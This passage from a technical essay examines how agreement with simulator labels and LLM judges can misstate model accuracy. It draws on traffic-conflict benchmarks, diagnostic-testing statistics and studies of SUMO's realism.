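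The mixed set may also contain a simpler clue, the number of cars. More cars make more pairs that could conflict. Suppose each pair has a 10% chance of conflicting, independently of the others. Then 10% of two-car scenes would contain a conflict, compared with 47% of four-car scenes and 95% of eight-car scenes. If all sizes from two to eight were equally common before the researchers balanced the labels, a model that answered "yes" whenever it counted five or more cars would score about 77% on the balanced set.

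The 10% is an invented figure, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers balanced the labels separately for each number of cars. If they didn't, the number of cars could be a clue to the label. That would explain why untrained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 both scored about 61% on the mixed set but close to 50% when the number of cars was fixed. The gap may also arise because small scenes are easier. Counting cars can't explain the 81% on the four-car set, where the number never varies. Publishing the share of "conflict" labels for each number of cars would show whether the number is a clue to the label.

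In a later study, *Visual Reasoning at Urban Intersections* (2025), the same researchers, Masri, Ashqar and Elhenawy, labelled 700 cases by hand instead of using the program's labels. The cases came from drone footage of real junctions without traffic lights, and each consists of three frames taken half a second apart. On 140 test cases, a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 67.1% with a short prompt and 77.1% with a longer one that described the lanes, stated which road had priority and gave an example of an unresolved conflict.

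The 14-case difference suggests that spelling out the task helps even after fine-tuning, although the longer prompt changed several things at once. With the longer prompt, the model without fine-tuning scored 57.1%, or 80 of the 140 cases. The paper also gives 58.4%, which matches 409 of all 700 cases. Human labels do not remove the ambiguity about fine-tuning, because a model can also learn particular annotators' thresholds.

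### Scoring the written advice

Masri and colleagues also scored the reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote about each scene. The reference texts came from the Python program, and the paper says that traffic engineering experts validated them. The scores were high:

| Part of the report | Four cars | Two to eight cars |
|---|---|---|
| Which cars conflict | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Who must yield | 0.91 | 0.81 |
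| Order of priority | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Waiting times | 0.92 | 0.86 |

These numbers are ROUGE-L scores. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and other words may come in between. It starts from the longest such sequence:

recall = length of the shared sequence ÷ number of words in the reference

precision = length of the shared sequence ÷ number of words in the model's text

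The score usually reported is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals both of them when the texts are the same length.

One line in the printed example is "Vehicle V7155 must yield to Vehicle V6439". If the model swaps the cars and writes "Vehicle V6439 must yield to Vehicle V7155", it gives the right of way to the wrong car but still scores about 0.71 out of 1. Both sentences have seven words, and the longest sequence they share, "Vehicle must yield to Vehicle", has five, so the score is 5/7.

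A correct answer worded differently scores much lower. "V6439 goes first, V7155 waits" gives the same instruction as the reference, but the longest sequence the two share is a single word, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1/7 and the score is about 0.17.

A reversed instruction lowers the score even less in a longer report. The printed example has four yielding instructions of nine words each, including the "Potential conflict" that begins every line. If a model copied all four but reversed one, it would match 34 of the 36 words and score 0.94. The fine-tuned model scored only 0.91 for yielding decisions on four-car scenes, so it could have got more than one in every four instructions wrong on average.

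The score for waiting times has the same weakness. A line such as "Vehicle V5182: 1 s" has four words, only one of which is the waiting time, so a model that got every waiting time wrong would still score 0.75. Fine-tuning makes the score a worse measure, because the model has been trained on thousands of reports with the same fixed wording and can reproduce it without getting the content right.

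A more informative score would ignore the wording. A parser could extract each pair of cars from the report, along with the car that must yield, and count how many instructions match the reference. The swapped sentence would score zero, and the reworded one would get full credit if the parser could read it. The score would still measure agreement with the priority decisions of the program that produced the reference, including the one that sends a turning car ahead of a car going straight.

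Another option is to carry out the advice and measure what happens to the traffic. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) did this with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model decides which approaches to a junction have the right of way, and a conventional program turns its decisions into recommended speeds for cars in SUMO. With traffic close to the junction's capacity, the average waiting time was 93% lower than with fixed-cycle traffic lights. Because the simulation measures the effects of the model's decisions, the result does not depend on how closely the model's wording matches a reference text.

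## When agreement with a simulator overstates accuracy

Suppose a question asks how long a sheet of paper takes to fall 2 metres, and the simulator that supplies the label ignores air resistance. The label is 0.64 seconds, which is too short for real paper. A model that applies the free-fall formula gives the same answer and is marked correct, while a model that answers 1.5 seconds is marked wrong even though it may be much closer to the truth.

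The 0.64-second answer is a shared error, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer as the simulator label. Shared errors raise the agreement score relative to true accuracy, while correct answers that the scorer rejects lower it.

### How far agreement can stray from accuracy

Let *A* be the agreement score and *a* the true accuracy. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the simulator is wrong and the model gives the same answer, and *r* the share in which the simulator is wrong and the model is right.

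The model and the simulator match when both are right. The model is right in a share *a* of the cases, but the simulator is wrong in *r* of these, which leaves *a* − *r*. They also match when both give the same wrong answer, which adds *m*. So

*A* = *a* − *r* + *m*

The gap between the score and the true accuracy is *m* − *r*, and the score is inflated exactly when *m* exceeds *r*.

The simulator's own error rate, *e*, limits this gap. The cases in *m* and *r* do not overlap, and the simulator is wrong in all of them, so *m* + *r* can't exceed *e*. The gap is widest when one of the two accounts for all of the simulator's errors and the other is zero. Therefore

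*a* − *e* ≤ *A* ≤ *a* + *e*

If the simulator is wrong in 5% of cases, a model's agreement score is within 5 points of its true accuracy. That may be enough to tell a good model from a useless one, but not to rank two models that are 3 points apart.

The formula assumes that every question has one right answer and that a match is exact. A 5% tolerance complicates this slightly. If the label is 4% too high and the model's answer is 4% too low, both are within 5% of the truth, but they are nearly 8% apart, so they don't count as a match.

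### Two sources that are each right 80% of the time

With yes-or-no questions, a model that doesn't repeat the simulator's wrong answer must be right, so *m* and *r* add up to exactly *e*. If the model and the simulator are each right on 80 of 100 such questions, the agreement score depends only on how many of the simulator's 20 errors the model repeats.

| Simulator errors the model repeats | *m* | *r* | Agreement score | True accuracy |
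|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 (independent errors) | 4% | 16% | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 15 | 15% | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| All 20 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, the model is as accurate on the questions the simulator gets wrong as on the rest. It loses a point for each of the 16 it gets right out of those 20 and gains only 4 points from shared errors, so a good model looks worse than it is. Even a perfect model would score only 80% here. In general, when errors are independent, agreement minus accuracy is *e*(1 − 2*a*), where *e* is the simulator's error rate and *a* is the model's accuracy. This is negative for any model that is right more than half the time.

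Agreement overstates accuracy when the model and the simulator share a false assumption. If both assume that drivers hold a constant speed, both will be wrong in scenes where a driver brakes, and their shared errors will be scored as correct answers. The score is the same whether the model got the assumption from a textbook, the prompt or its training labels.

Agreement overstates the model's accuracy only when the model repeats more than half of the simulator's errors. In this example, that requires a correlation between the two sets of errors above 0.375. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that positively dependent errors can also bias the measured accuracy of medical tests in either direction, depending partly on how common the disease is. Some researchers had assumed that such errors always make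 a test look more accurate than it is.

A very high agreement score can itself be evidence that the model shares the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator is wrong in 20% of cases and the agreement score is 94%. The model disagreed with the simulator in only 6% of cases, so it corrected the simulator in at most 6% of cases and repeated its errors in at least 14%. The model's true accuracy is therefore at most 94 − 14 + 6, or 86%. By the same reasoning, if the simulator's error rate is *e*, any score above 1 − *e*/2 must overstate accuracy. This test requires an estimate of *e*, but not a list of the wrong labels.

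Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, worked through a similar case with a classifier that is right 80% of the time and a reference that is right 90% of the time. The classifier's apparent accuracy was 74% when their errors were independent and 90% when they were shared. Foody also tried a classifier no better than a coin toss, with a reference that was wrong 30% of the time. If the classifier repeats all of the reference's errors, the two agree 80% of the time, because both are right in 50% of cases and both make the same error in another 30%.

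### Rare events hide the damage

Suppose 50 of 1,000 traffic scenes are dangerous. The simulator misses 30 of them and raises no false alarms, so it labels 20 scenes "dangerous" and 980 "safe". Its error rate is only 3%. The table compares three models on these scenes.

| Model | Agreement score | True accuracy | Dangers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the simulator | 100% | 97% | 20 of 50 |
| Always answers "safe" | 98% | 95% | 0 of 50 |
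| Makes no mistakes | 97% | 100% | 50 of 50 |

The model that copies the simulator has perfect agreement with it and 97% true accuracy, but it finds only 40% of the dangers. The model that is always right ranks last on agreement, behind one that never detects a danger.

All three scores are within the 3-point bound, but the simulator's errors all fall on the 50 scenes that matter most. Its error rate on those scenes is 60%, so agreement there can differ from the true detection rate by up to 60 points.

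Precision and recall normally show when a model ignores a rare class, but they help little here because they are calculated from the same labels. The copying model scores 100% on both, while the perfect model has 100% recall but 40% precision, because the labels count 30 of its 50 correct warnings as false alarms. In one of Foody's examples, 10% of cases were positive and the reference was wrong 10% of the time. Errors shared by the classifier and the reference raised the classifier's apparent precision from 0.31 to 0.65.

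Language models can also miss the same cases in the less common class. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested whether 14 models could tell valid labels from invalid ones. The models unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid labels, but only 2% of the invalid ones. They all missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among them could have caught those.

### Lessons from diagnostic testing

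Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an existing one that is sometimes wrong. Their two basic measures are sensitivity, also called recall, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. For any other comparison, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", and warns: "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." By that rule, a paper that scores a model against an unvalidated simulator would report agreement, not accuracy.

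Renaming the measure doesn't correct the number. Rechecking only the disagreements doesn't either, because the two tests agree when they make the same error. For studies that can't use the reference standard on everyone, the FDA therefore suggests designs that also check a random sample of the agreements.

#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) deals with how to estimate the share of people who have a disease from an imperfect test. Some positive results come from people with the disease and others are false alarms:

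observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

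Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same correction when one language model marks another's answers. A correct answer replaces the disease, and the judge's approval replaces the positive test. With a simulator as the judge, *a* is the true share of correct answers and *A* is the share the simulator labels correct. Sensitivity is the share of the model's right answers that the label accepts, and the right answers it rejects make up *r*. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the label rejects, and the wrong answers it accepts make up *m*. The Rogan-Gladen equation is therefore another form of *A* = *a* − *r* + *m*.

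In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time therefore scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

The correction needs error rates that apply to the model under test. Suppose a researcher knows only that the simulator is wrong 20% of the time, and assumes that its errors are independent of the model's. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.8, and the corrected accuracy is (*A* − 0.2) ÷ 0.6. For the model in the earlier table with independent errors, the formula turns 68% into the correct 80%.

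If that model repeats 7 of the simulator's 20 errors, its agreement score is 74%, which the correction turns into 90%. The corrected figure looks plausible but is further from the true 80% than the raw score. If the model repeats all 20 errors, the correction gives 133%. This impossible result at least shows that the assumed error rates are wrong.

When the model and the simulator use the same textbook rules, their errors are unlikely to be independent. The researcher then has to measure how often the simulator labels this model's wrong answers as correct, which requires cases labelled independently of the simulator. The measured rates may not apply to the next model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates requires the judge to behave the same way across models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that, in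 general, researchers cannot apply a judge's error rates from one agent to another.

If the simulator makes every error the model makes, its labels mark all of the model's answers as correct, and the agreement score is 100% whatever the model's true accuracy. Even correctly measured sensitivity and specificity can't be used to correct this score. Sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, so the correction divides zero by zero.

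A simulator that never outputs "dangerous" causes a related problem when researchers use it to estimate how common dangers are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a model judge that reported no failures in a batch of an agent's work, and argues that without independent human data, a reported rate of 0% doesn't limit how high the true failure rate could be.

#### The Hui-Walter method

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests when nobody knows who has the disease. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population provides three independent proportions: the shares positive on both tests, on only the first and on only the second. Together, the populations provide six proportions for estimating six unknowns: the false positive and false negative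 rates of each test, and the prevalence in each population.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the two tests' errors are independent among people with the same true condition. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Their own example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, which work on related principles. They combined results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases respectively. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The independence assumption seems to have done little harm there, but finding that out required a third, different kind of test, the bacterial culture.

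A researcher could try the same method on a model and a simulator, using busy and quiet junctions as the two populations. If the model copies the simulator in the 1,000 scenes described earlier, the two never disagree, and the data perfectly fit a solution in which neither makes errors and 2% of the scenes are dangerous. In fact, 5% are dangerous and both miss most of them. The assumption that error rates are the same at busy and quiet junctions is also doubtful, since a simulator's rules for driver behaviour may work better in light traffic than in a queue.

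Veterinary studies show how researchers decide whether independence is plausible. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* justifies assuming independence because one of its tests looks for antibodies and the other for the bacterium's DNA. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* rejects the assumption for two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process. A model and a simulator that both divide distance by speed and apply a cut-off resemble the two antibody tests.

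#### Adding more tests

With three or more tests, researchers can use latent class models, which treat the true condition as an unobserved variable and estimate it from the pattern of results. Some allow tests to depend on each other, but the researcher has to specify which ones do.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulates what happens when that choice is wrong. Each data set had results for 500 people on four similar blood tests and one independent culture test with a specificity of 99%. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. A latent class model that assumed independence then underestimated the culture test's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of the data sets.

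A likely explanation is that the statistical model classifies an infected person as healthy when all four blood tests miss the infection, so it counts a correct positive from the culture test as a false alarm. Something similar could happen when an engineer, a simulator and several language models label the same traffic scenes. If the simulator and the language models make the same mistakes, the engineer's correct labels will look wrong.

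Still, Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, as people do when they rely on a raw agreement score. When they treated the culture test as perfect, they underestimated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 points.

### Model judges without gold labels

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, often without "gold" labels (labels they trust as correct). Studies of these judges have measured how often models make the same errors.

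*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

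When some of the models' answers were used as the answer key for the rest, each of these judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and marked down models that were more accurate. The formula explains the pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 20% of the questions. A model with 60% true accuracy might lose 5 points by answering correctly where the key is wrong and gain 9 by repeating the key's errors, for a score of 64%. A model with 90% true accuracy might lose 12 and gain 5, for a score of 83%. These invented numbers illustrate how an imperfect key can shrink the gap between a weak model and a strong one, here from 30 points to 19.

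*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found strongly correlated errors among more recent models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses with 91–93% accuracy on a general test set, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each right 92% of the time share about 60% of their errors. Using one as the answer key for the other would inflate the other's measured accuracy by one to two percentage points.

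On a set of safety-related comparisons, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The same calculation gives an agreement score of about 83%, which overstates their accuracy by 12 points. Shared errors inflate the score more on hard questions because the models make more errors on them.

These are correlations between language models. A simulator doesn't learn from the same text, so its errors may overlap less with a model's, except where both rely on the same rule. Models' errors may also overlap partly because some questions are harder than others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one test, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent, but notes that item difficulty could produce such clusters. When Hossain and colleagues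 adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on the general set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety set.

Adding judges therefore helps only a little. Ten smaller judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure based on split votes is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong, so a lack of disagreement doesn't prove that a label is safe. If five models and a simulator all give 0.64 seconds for the falling paper, the sixth result adds very little evidence that the figure is correct.

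Some statistical methods try to avoid the need for gold labels by modelling the dependence between judgements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a model's error rates from repeated judgements. Under certain conditions it needs no gold labels, but it acknowledges that the results are then more sensitive to errors in the statistical model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts create dense correlations between judges that simple groupings can't capture.

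*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes no assumption about how the errors depend on each other, so the data determine only a range of answers. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes a similar approach to medical tests. If a simulator is wrong 10% of the time and the agreement score is 90%, the bound derived earlier puts true accuracy between 80% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires outside information about the shared errors, which Hossain and colleagues recommend getting from a small set of trusted examples.

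Some questions have no single gold label, as with the ball dropped onto a floor of unknown bounciness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied judges on items where human ratings may not settle on one correct answer. They found that the usual practice of combining the ratings into one label per item could select a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their alternative methods.

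*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) examines labels that come from how an item was generated rather than from a fresh reading of it. Such labels can be correct and still be useless for validating judgement if surface features, such as the number of cars in a junction scene, are enough to predict them.

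## What simulators assume and how well they match the world

A label can follow correctly from the wording of a question and still be wrong about the world, because every simulator leaves something out. Traffic simulators, for example, leave out most of the mistakes drivers make. That omission decides the answer to some questions, though it matters little for others.

### Drivers who can always stop

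SUMO's default rule for following another car is the Krauss model, which Stefan Krauss and two colleagues published in 1997. In this model, drivers never exceed a "safe speed", from which they could still stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. A speed is safe as long as

reaction distance + own braking distance ≤ gap + braking distance of the car ahead

A car at speed *v* covers *vτ* metres during a reaction time *τ*, and another *v*²/(2*b*) metres while braking at a rate *b*. If the gap is *g*, the car ahead travels at speed *u* and both cars brake equally hard, the highest safe speed is

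*v* = −*bτ* + √(*b*²*τ*² + *u*² + 2*bg*)

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), both can brake at 4.5 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1 second to react. Once the brakes are on, each car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 4.5), or 25 metres, to stop. These distances cancel, so the gap only has to cover the 15 metres that the rear car travels before its driver reacts. With a gap of 15 metres, the formula gives a safe speed of 15 m/s.

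A driver looking at a phone who reacts after 2.5 seconds would need a gap of 37.5 metres. With only 15 metres, this driver hits the car ahead about 2.6 seconds after it starts to brake, at a closing speed of 11.25 m/s, or about 40 km/h. The default model contains no such driver, because every driver in it keeps a gap long enough for their reaction time. Ordinary car following therefore can't produce a crash, however heavy the traffic.

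SUMO can still produce a conflict. Its drivers also leave a minimum gap of 2.5 metres when they stop, so the two cars would start 17.5 metres apart. If the first car brakes to a standstill and the second brakes equally hard 1 second later, the time to collision falls to about 1.1 seconds. This is well below the 3-second default threshold in SUMO's logging component, so the label is "conflict", even though the driving model's rules guarantee that the cars won't touch. Two real cars with the same speeds and gap could collide. If a test asks whether the second car will hit the first, the simulator's label is always "no", and a language model that assumes an attentive driver will give the same answer.

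Drivers' reaction times also depend on the length of the simulation step. According to *Safety*, a page of SUMO's documentation, drivers respond to the traffic as it stood one step earlier, so their reaction time is at least one step, which is 1 second by default. The time gap they try to keep is a separate parameter. A researcher who shortens the step to 0.1 seconds for smoother trajectories therefore also gets drivers who react in 0.1 seconds but keep a gap meant for a 1-second reaction. In the example, they would use up only 1.5 metres of their 15-metre gap. To avoid this, the researcher has to set the interval between a driver's decisions separately from the step.

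### What counts as a collision

In SUMO, what counts as a collision depends on the settings. By default, SUMO registers a collision between two cars on the same stretch of road as soon as the gap falls below the minimum of 2.5 metres, so a car that stops 2 metres behind another counts as having collided with it. This threshold is meant to expose faults in the car-following model, which should never let the gap get so small. Users who want to count only physical contact have to change an option.

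Inside a junction, the default setting misses collisions instead. SUMO checks for overlapping vehicles there only if the user turns on another option, and it never registers collisions at "unregulated" junctions. Two cars could drive through each other in the middle of a crossing, and a researcher who labelled junction scenarios from the collision record would get "no collision", even though these are the events the questions are about.

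Researchers can also set what happens after a collision. By default, SUMO moves the car behind to the next road on its route, and traffic continues. A collision between a car and a pedestrian only triggers a warning. Unless the researcher sets the program to hold the cars in place for a while, any label taken from later in the run, such as the average delay, leaves out the effect of a wreck blocking the road.

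### Simulating driver errors

One proposal is to add the missing errors to the simulation, and SUMO offers many ways to do so. With a step of 0.5 seconds, a researcher can create the late driver from the example by having the driver reconsider their speed only every 2.5 seconds while still keeping a 1-second gap. Other settings make drivers misjudge how hard the car ahead can brake, drive on for some time after a light has turned red, or ignore slow-moving cars that have priority. The documentation calls simulating unsafe behaviour "a developing subject".

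These settings make crashes possible, but the researcher decides how often they happen. If 1 in 1,000 drivers fails to give way and a tenth of those hit another car, a simulation of 100,000 crossings will produce about 10 crashes. Changing the first figure to 1 in 500 raises that to about 20. The program contains no evidence of which figure is right, so its crash rates are only as accurate as the field data behind the error rates.

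The problem is easier to solve for a single scenario because the question can state the error. If the question says "The driver behind reacts after 2.5 seconds", the language model and the simulator use the same reaction time, and nobody has to know how common such drivers are.

### Simulated conflicts and real crashes

*Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (Federal Highway Administration, 2008) reports a test of whether simulated conflicts predict where crashes happen, using 83 junctions in British Columbia. All the junctions had four legs and traffic lights, and the researchers did not select them for bad safety records. They ran five one-hour simulations of each junction in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, and counted an encounter as a conflict if the time to collision was 1.5 seconds or less. The crash data came from at least three years of insurance claims and included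 only crashes between vehicles.

The researchers then ranked the junctions by simulated conflicts and by crashes per year. For comparison, they also ranked them by average daily traffic, which requires no simulation.

| Comparison with crash records | Simulated conflicts | Daily traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all crashes | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation, rear-end crashes | 0.47 | 0.80 |
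| Rank correlation, lane-change crashes | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation, crossing crashes | too few conflicts | 0.50 |
| Fit of the better regression (R²) | 0.41 | 0.68 |

At these 83 junctions, traffic counts predicted crashes much better than simulated conflicts did. The conflicts' correlations with crashes were still statistically significant, and their R² of 0.41 is respectable for the field, since earlier models based on traffic volume had reached 0.25 to 0.41 at other sets of junctions.

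Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two could be correlated even if the simulation captured nothing else about safety. To check this, FHWA looked for junctions with significantly more crashes or conflicts than their traffic volume would predict. It found 20 with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, compared with about three expected by chance if the lists were unrelated. The rank correlations between excess conflicts and excess crashes, calculated in two ways, were 0.001 and 0.033. The simulation seems to have identified busy junctions, but there was no sign that it could identify those that were dangerous for their traffic volume.

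The comparison put the simulator at a disadvantage in some respects. The simulations covered only the morning peak, while the crash records covered the whole day, and daily traffic ranged from 20 to 51 times the peak-hour volume. The researchers had aerial photographs of only 19 junctions and worked from schematic drawings for the other 64. The simulations also left out trucks, pedestrians and parked cars. FHWA warned that the test of excess crashes may not be conclusive, because conflicts and crashes respond differently to traffic. According to its regressions, doubling the traffic on both roads multiplies crashes by about 3.3 but simulated conflicts by only about 1.7.

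The types of event differed even more than the totals:

| Type | Share of simulated conflicts | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 94.2% | 67.5% |
| Lane change | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Crossing paths | 0.2% | 19.9% |

Most junction questions are about crossing paths, but these almost disappeared from the simulation, partly because of how the researchers repaired their models. In early runs, cars often drove through one another, so the researchers made turning drivers wait for a gap of at least 5 seconds instead of 3 and added rules about who gives way. At one junction, increasing the number of give-way rules from 8 to 32 reduced the simulated crashes from 28 to 6, but it also reduced the crossing conflicts from 22 to 4. The researchers excluded the remaining simulated crashes from the analysis because most looked like faults in the traffic model.

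The analysis may have excluded more crossing conflicts because it counted an encounter only if the second car reached the shared spot within 5 seconds of the first one leaving it. A driver who started a turn, braked hard and gave up would often take longer than that, so the near miss would not count. FHWA later concluded that this filter was a mistake.

The choice of simulator matters too. FHWA also modelled several junctions in four different programs and mapped the conflicts that each one produced. These are the totals for three of the junctions in the morning peak:

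| Junction | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| 2 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| 3 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |

All four programs rank the junctions in the same order by number of conflicts, but their totals for the first junction differ by a factor of about 25. The second junction has 3.7 times as many conflicts as the first in AIMSUN but only 3% more in TEXAS. The choice of program would therefore affect the label for "are there more than 100 conflicts?" but not the label for "which junction has more conflicts?"

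Later comparisons elsewhere have had mixed results. At ten junctions with traffic lights near Nanjing, China, simulated rear-end conflicts matched those on the road reasonably well, but the simulation poorly reflected conflicts caused by unexpected manoeuvres such as illegal lane changes. At four junctions in Coimbra, Portugal, simulated conflicts rose and fell over the day much as observed ones did, but the simulation consistently produced too few. The match was worst at a roundabout where the model omitted a pedestrian crossing that sometimes caused queues back to the roundabout. Both comparisons used conflicts that people observed on the road, so they don't show how well simulated conflicts predict crashes.

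### SUMO against recorded traffic

Another way to test a traffic simulator is to compare its cars with real ones, second by second. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) does this with traffic recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. In Waymo's public challenge for simulators, a program receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. SUMO scored 0.653 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.751, from SMART, a simulator that learns from recordings how road users move.

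The realism score is a weighted average of scores for nine features, which fall into three groups:

| Features | SUMO | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Motion: speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Map: leaving the road, distance to the road's edge | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The challenge scores each feature by how probable the recorded value is, given the spread of values across the 32 simulated versions. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because a real driver does only one of several plausible things. A score of 0.653 therefore doesn't mean SUMO is right in 65% of cases, and it can't be used as the simulator's accuracy in the formulas for correcting an agreement score.

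Liang's results also include position error, which is more relevant to labels. Even in the best of SUMO's 32 versions, road users were on average 5.8 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 1.5 metres for SMART. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.8 metres in about 0.4 seconds, and an error that large can easily move a pair of arrivals across a cut-off.

These results also come from a version of SUMO that Liang adapted by fitting some driver parameters to the recordings, drawing others at random, and adding rules for parked cars and for vehicles outside the road network. The simulated drivers still don't include the late driver from the example. About 95% of them aim for a time gap between 0.82 and 1.22 seconds, and a driver with a longer time gap just stays further back.

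Liang also ran the simulators for 60 seconds and found a collision rate of 0.47% for SUMO, 0.35% for SMART and 25% for another learned simulator, TrafficBots. The low rates are good evidence that SUMO and SMART remain stable in longer runs, but poor evidence about crash risk. If 0.47% is the share of vehicles that collide within a minute, each vehicle would collide about once every three and a half hours of driving. Real drivers crash far less often, so most of these collisions are presumably artefacts.

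SUMO does not model some behaviour at all. Liang's examples include drivers inching forward to signal their intentions, three-point turns, pedestrians crossing wherever they like and cyclists riding against the traffic. A language model's answer that includes one of these possibilities may be correct about real traffic and still contradict the label.

### Contact and friction

Physics engines start from well-established laws, but each scene adds its own assumptions. A rigid-body engine approximates contact, assumes that objects never bend or dent, and usually reduces the friction between two surfaces to one or a few coefficients.

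Even if numerical error is negligible, the choice of friction coefficient can determine the label. A block that slides across a level floor at speed *v* stops after *v*²/(2*μg*) metres, where *μ* is the coefficient and *g* is gravity. At 2 m/s, that is 0.68 metres if the coefficient is 0.3 and 0.51 metres if it is 0.4. The difference is 25%, or five times the tolerance that PhysMent and Sim2Reason allow. Dust or wear can easily change a real coefficient by 0.1.

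The values in a simulated scene are often educated guesses. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot test that uses a library of 12,485 rigid tabletop objects. The developers' software infers a rough material class from each object's appearance and type, then assigns typical physical properties for that class, so nobody measured each object's friction. This is a sensible way to build a large library, but a simulator with correct equations can still use the wrong values for a particular mug.

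### The same physics in real and simulated scenes

In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can read images do equally well on real and simulated scenes. They filmed tabletop experiments on balance, levers and inertia, and built similar scenes in a two-dimensional physics engine. They compared nine models on questions about an object's centre of mass, using matched real and simulated videos.

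| Model | Real videos | Simulated videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% | 37.5% |

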